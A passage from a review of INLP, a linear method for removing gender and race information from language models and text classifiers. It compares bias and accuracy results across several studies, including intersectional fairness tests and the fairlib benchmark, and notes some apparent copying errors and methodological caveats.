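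These figures are weak evidence about INLP, because most of them seem to come from the 2022 survey rather than from a new run:

| BERT result | 2022 survey, before and after INLP | 2026 comparison, before and after INLP |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 57.25 → 51.15 | 58.01 → 51.15 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 62.33 → 67.96 | 58.12 → 67.96 |
| StereoSet, gender | 60.28 → 57.25 | 60.28 → 67.25 |
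| StereoSet, race | 57.03 → 57.29 | 57.03 → 57.29 |

Three of the four scores after INLP are identical to two decimal places. The fourth differs by one digit, so 67.25 is probably a copying error for 57.25. With 67.25, INLP's 3-point improvement on gender becomes a 7-point deterioration. The CrowS-Pairs scores before INLP are different, which increases INLP's apparent harm on race from 5.6 points to 9.8. GPT-2's CrowS-Pairs scores match the survey's before and after INLP, but its StereoSet scores don't.

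The comparison also includes LLaMA-2, a 2023 model released after the survey. INLP lowered its StereoSet gender score from 70.60 to 63.97, but its CrowS-Pairs gender score barely changed (60.30 to 60.37). For race, INLP lowered the StereoSet score by 0.5 points and the CrowS-Pairs score by 2.0. The table has no language modeling scores, so readers can't estimate how much of the drop in the StereoSet gender score came from damage to the model.

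## Comparisons on text classifiers, including intersectional groups

Ravfogel and colleagues designed INLP for classifiers, and several teams have since compared it with other methods for debiasing them. These teams score bias by the TPR gap or a similar metric, which measures bias in the classifier's decisions, so the doubts about intrinsic benchmarks don't apply. The drawback is that most of the teams were also proposing a rival method.

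In *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases* (2021), Subramanian, Han and colleagues at the University of Melbourne extended INLP to several protected attributes at once and compared it with a type of model that was new to natural language processing.

### Single groups and their combinations

A classifier can be fair to women and to people of color but unfair to women of color. Fairness researchers call this *gerrymandering*. Suppose a hate speech detector catches 90% of the hateful tweets by white men and by women of color, but only 70% of those by white women and by men of color. If the four groups are equally large, the rate is 80% for women, men, white people and people of color. A test on gender or race alone would show no gap, even though the rates for white men and white women differ by 20 points.

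Subramanian and colleagues compared three ways of grouping people, here with gender and race as the example:

- **Single groups:** women, men, white people and people of color.
- **Full combinations:** white women, women of color, white men and men of color.
- **All overlapping groups:** all eight of the above.

The number of groups grows quickly with the number of attributes. The hate speech data have four binary attributes: the author's gender, age, location and race. A group can have either value of each attribute or leave it unspecified, which gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Excluding the one that specifies nothing and so covers everybody leaves 80 overlapping groups, only eight of which are defined by a single attribute.

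### Extending INLP to 80 groups

The obvious extension of INLP trains a classifier for each group in every round, then removes every direction that any of the classifiers used. With 80 groups, a round can remove up to 80 dimensions. Performance collapsed after four rounds, when INLP could have removed as many as 320 dimensions.

Subramanian and colleagues instead removed one direction per round. They stacked the weights of all the classifiers, computed the principal component (the main direction of variation among them), projected the data onto its nullspace, and trained new classifiers on the projected data in the next round. This removes group information more slowly, but it gives the user many more stopping points between full accuracy and full removal, and it produced a much better tradeoff on the hate speech data.

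### The constrained model

The competing method enforces fairness during training by minimizing the classifier's errors while keeping each group's true positive rate within a set limit of the overall rate. The limit is stricter for groups with few positive examples. Training is a two-player game in which one player adjusts the model to reduce errors and penalties, and the other raises the penalties for constraints that the model violates.

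This model has a built-in advantage because it optimizes nearly the same quantity that the comparison measures. INLP removes group information without optimizing for the task or the true positive rate.

For each of the overlapping groups, Subramanian and colleagues calculated the difference between the group's true positive rate and the overall rate. They call the mean of these differences the average violation and the largest one the maximum violation. They measured performance by F1, which counts both missed cases and false alarms. For each method, they chose the version with the lowest average violation that lost no more than 5% or 10% of performance on development data, then scored it on separate test data. These are the hate speech results with a loss of up to 10% allowed:

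| Method | F1 | Average violation | Maximum violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.806 | 0.102 | 0.338 |
| INLP, single groups | 0.732 | 0.076 | 0.242 |
| INLP, full combinations | 0.736 | 0.064 | 0.258 |
| INLP, all overlapping groups | 0.737 | 0.054 | 0.199 |
| Constrained, single groups | 0.724 | 0.031 | 0.274 |
| Constrained, full combinations | 0.746 | 0.043 | 0.172 |
| Constrained, all overlapping groups | 0.715 | 0.047 | 0.150 |

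INLP clearly benefited from the extra groups, with no loss in F1, but the benefit depended on how much loss was allowed. When only a 5% loss was allowed, INLP on all overlapping groups had the highest average violation of the three INLP versions (0.086), and its maximum violation (0.453) was worse than with no debiasing.

The constrained models did better overall. Even with the 5% limit, the single-group version had an average violation of 0.048 and an F1 of 0.777, both better than INLP's best 10% result.

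Subramanian and colleagues write that the model constrained on all overlapping groups was the fairest on both measures. Their table supports this only for the maximum violation, since the single-group version had the lowest average violation under both limits.

Small differences in the maximum violation probably mean little. The test set has about 5,000 tweets, or roughly 300 for each of the 16 combinations of all four attributes, and only the hateful ones count toward the true positive rate. The maximum depends on a single group, which may well be one of the smallest. The table also has no error margins.

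The second task was to tell nurses from surgeons by their biographies, with gender and the wealth of the person's country as protected attributes. In these data, 90% of the surgeons are men and 87% of the nurses are women. Without giving up much more accuracy, INLP lowered the average violation only from 0.100 to 0.087 at best, while the constrained model on single groups reached 0.028.

A poor implementation probably doesn't explain INLP's results, since Subramanian and colleagues thank Michael Twiton, one of INLP's original authors, for input on the method. They still see a use for INLP where retraining a model is impossible or undesirable, whereas the constrained model needs full training.

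### INLP in the fairlib comparison

Four of the same researchers took part in a broader comparison in *fairlib* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2022). The team used fairlib, an open-source library with 14 debiasing methods, to tune and select models consistently. They compared INLP with seven other methods on the tweets and biographies that Ravfogel and colleagues had used in 2020. With better tuning, INLP and three of the others did better than in their original papers.

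To rank the methods, they used the *distance to the optimum*. It treats accuracy and fairness (100 minus the TPR gap) as coordinates and measures the straight-line distance to a perfect score of 100 on both. On tweet sentiment, INLP had an accuracy of 73.34 and a fairness of 85.60, so its distance was

√((100 − 73.34)² + (100 − 85.60)²) = √(26.66² + 14.40²) = 30.30.

INLP was the weakest of the eight methods on tweets, although it was far better than no debiasing, which had a distance of 47.68 (lower is better). The best method had a distance of 26.27. It used a form of adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to recover the protected attribute and the main model is trained to prevent this. On biographies, INLP was fifth of eight with a distance of 21.04, compared with 23.17 for no debiasing and 18.73 for the best method, which balanced the training data by gender within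 occupations.

A single distance can't reflect every user's priorities. At 70% accuracy on biographies, which some users might accept, INLP reached a fairness of about 95, compared with about 89 for the team's own contrastive method, which had a worse distance than no debiasing. The comparison was not neutral, because six of the seven rivals, including the winners on both tasks, came from papers by members of the fairlib team, although the shared tuning procedure makes favoritism less likely.

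INLP's scores come from one run, while the other methods' scores are averages over five runs with different random seeds. Shen and colleagues explain that INLP's results after a fixed number of rounds depend heavily on the seed. They could have chosen the number of rounds separately for each seed, but that might have favored INLP because the other methods had to keep fixed settings. The table lists INLP's standard deviation as 0 because there was only one run, so it doesn't measure INLP's stability.

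### The same tests in other papers

Four papers that propose rival methods also ran INLP on the tweets and biographies:

- Shen, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations*, again from Melbourne, trained a network to place examples of the same class close together while mixing the protected groups.
- Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022), in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, from the University of North Carolina, proposed FaRM, which makes representations within a protected group as unlike each other as possible.
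- Maheshwari, Denis and colleagues (2022), in *Fair NLP Models with Differentially Private Text Encoders*, from Lille, proposed FEDERATE, which combines adversarial training with random noise that limits what anyone can infer from a representation.
- Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, from the Technion in Israel, generalized INLP by replacing its linear classifiers with small neural networks.

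The table shows their results for INLP beside those from 2020 and from fairlib. All figures are percentages or percentage points, given before and after INLP. The biography results use BERT without fine-tuning.

| Study | Tweets, accuracy | Tweets, TPR gap | Biographies, accuracy | Biographies, TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravfogel and colleagues | 84 → 67 | 45 → 15 | 80.9 → 75.2 | 18.4 → 9.5 |
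| Shen and colleagues, 2021 | 72.1 → 72.8 | 40.2 → 36.8 | 82.2 → 79.4 | 16.7 → 15.5 |
| Shen and colleagues, fairlib | 72.3 → 73.3 | 38.8 → 14.4 | 82.3 → 82.3 | 14.9 → 11.4 |
| Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi | 71.9 → 64.5 | 41 → 16 | 80.9 → 77.8 | 17.1 → 9.6 |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | 72.1 → 67.6 | 26.3 → 9.2 | 79.3 → 76.0 | 15.9 → 12.8 |
| Iskander and colleagues | 73.9 → 69.6 | 30.2 → 17.6 | 79.9 → 75.7 | 15.6 → 13.5 |

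INLP narrowed the gap in every case, but by very different amounts. On tweets, the remaining gap ranges from 9 to 37 points. Some of this variation comes from differences in data and measurement. For instance, Maheshwari and colleagues calculated the tweet gap for only one of the two sentiments. The standard deviation of the remaining gap was 3.5 points over ten runs in the 2021 Melbourne paper and 1.1 points over five runs in the Lille paper, so random seeds seem to explain less of the variation.

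The rule for choosing the number of rounds probably matters more, since it alone can make INLP appear to remove too little bias or lose too much accuracy. The two Melbourne papers had nearly the same starting point on tweets, yet INLP left a gap of 36.8 points in one and 14.4 in the other. In 2021, the team kept accuracy as close as possible to its best value and reduced the gap only within that limit. In fairlib, they minimized the distance to the optimum, which rewards a large reduction in the gap even if accuracy falls somewhat.

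Other methods' advantages over INLP also vary. On tweets, Maheshwari and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training was more accurate than INLP (75.2%) and fairer (a gap of 5.0 points). FEDERATE cut the gap further, to 1.8 points. On biographies, INLP left a slightly smaller gap than adversarial training (12.8 points against 13.1) but was three points less accurate. FEDERATE was better than INLP on both measures.

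FaRM's lead over INLP is less convincing. With BERT, FaRM reduced the biography gap to 7.9 points but lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 55.8%, while accuracy with INLP was 77.8%. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi attribute the drop in accuracy to the close link between gender and profession. On the most skewed tweets, the two methods performed similarly, with a 14-point gap and 63.5% accuracy for FaRM and a 16-point gap and 64.5% accuracy for INLP.

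Iskander and colleagues also tested R-LACE, the successor to INLP. INLP outranked R-LACE on SEAT and StereoSet in Drechsel and Herbold's rerun on language models, but it had no clear lead in these classification tests. On biographies with BERT, both methods left a gap of 13.5 points, but R-LACE kept an accuracy of 79.8% and INLP only 75.7%. On tweets, R-LACE had a smaller gap and higher accuracy. With RoBERTa, INLP narrowed the biography gap to 10.7 points, compared with 11.8 for R-LACE, but lost more accuracy.

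INLP did well in one of the 2021 Melbourne tests, on hate speech with the author's age as the protected attribute. It narrowed the TPR gap from 18.0 to 13.4 points, the smallest gap of any method, and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. On nurses and surgeons, it barely changed the gap (16.7 to 15.8), much as in the intersectional study, while the contrastive method reduced it to 4.9.

Work from 2025 adds little new evidence about INLP on text classifiers. *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (2025) lists the accuracy and fairness figures from the 2022 Melbourne experiments, and takes most of its baseline results from earlier papers. It reports INLP's distances to the optimum as 8.49 and 2.61, but these are on a different scale from fairlib's 30.30 and 21.04, so the lower numbers don't show an improvement. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) treats two nonlinear methods,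 FaRM and KRaM, as the state of the art. Newer methods also use INLP as a component. For example, *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) uses it to find the directions to remove from models that handle both images and text.

Newer linear methods have also had modest effects on the biographies. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), LEACE lowered the TPR gap from 14.2 to 12.1 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Retraining the last layer raised the gap to 13.1, undoing about half of the reduction.

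### Does removing an attribute make decisions fairer?

INLP is based on the idea that a classifier can't discriminate by an attribute it can't detect. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* by comparing the TPR gap with *leakage*, the accuracy with which a nonlinear network recovers the protected attribute from the representations. The paper shares most of its authors with fairlib and reports the same accuracy and fairness figures for INLP, so it is a new analysis but not an independent test of INLP.

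| Method | Tweets, leakage | Tweets, TPR gap | Biographies, leakage | Biographies, TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 87.9% | 38.8 | 98.0% | 14.9 |
| INLP | 86.7% | 14.4 | 97.6% | 11.4 |
| Gate | 100% | 9.9 | 100% | 9.6 |
| Contrastive method | 54.2% | 11.9 | 76.3% | 15.7 |

Gate gives the classifier the protected attribute and trains it on balanced data. Its leakage is total, but its gaps are among the smallest. The contrastive method hides the attribute best, but on biographies its gap is slightly larger than with no debiasing. Across all the methods, the correlation between fairness in the representations and fairness in decisions was 0.072 on tweets and −0.222 on biographies. These correlations deserve caution because, although the researchers drew 20,000 simulated points for each of five groups of methods, the points are based on only eight methods with up to five runs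 each. The individual cases are more persuasive, and Gate alone is enough to show that fair decisions don't require hiding the protected attribute.

Linear guarding may explain why INLP reduced the tweet gap by 24 points but leakage by only one. A final linear layer may be unable to use much of the information that the nonlinear network recovers.

Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argue in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* that a model's associations between groups and loaded words can be independent of its unequal performance across groups. A better SEAT score therefore does not guarantee a smaller TPR gap.

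Removal can also fail for a mathematical reason. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) show in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that if representations carry no information about group membership, every group must receive each decision at the same rate. If the correct answer is "yes" more often for some groups than for others, some decisions must then be wrong. For two groups, the error rates add up to at least the difference between their true "yes" rates.

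If nurses and surgeons were equally common in the data, about 10% of the women and 87% of the men would be surgeons. A classifier that labeled the same share of each gender as surgeons would then have error rates for women and men that added up to at least 77 percentage points. INLP's linear removal doesn't fully equalize these shares, but the limit explains why removing gender reduces accuracy so much when gender closely tracks the label.

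For equal true positive rates, by contrast, the representations should not reveal gender within each occupation, but they may differ between women and men overall. Parikh and colleagues compared the two goals on tables of personal data and chest X-rays, using methods other than INLP. On Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, removing group information overall raised the gap in error rates from 0.28 to 0.40. Removing it separately within each income class lowered the gap to 0.08 and harmed the predictions less. But on a dataset about crime in different communities, the within-class approach raised the gap from 0.20 to 0.28.

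In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each round's gender classifier on a single profession, which moved INLP toward the goal of debiasing within each class. A rerun that trained the classifiers on all the biographies at once would have a different goal, so it could narrow the true positive rate (TPR) gap less.
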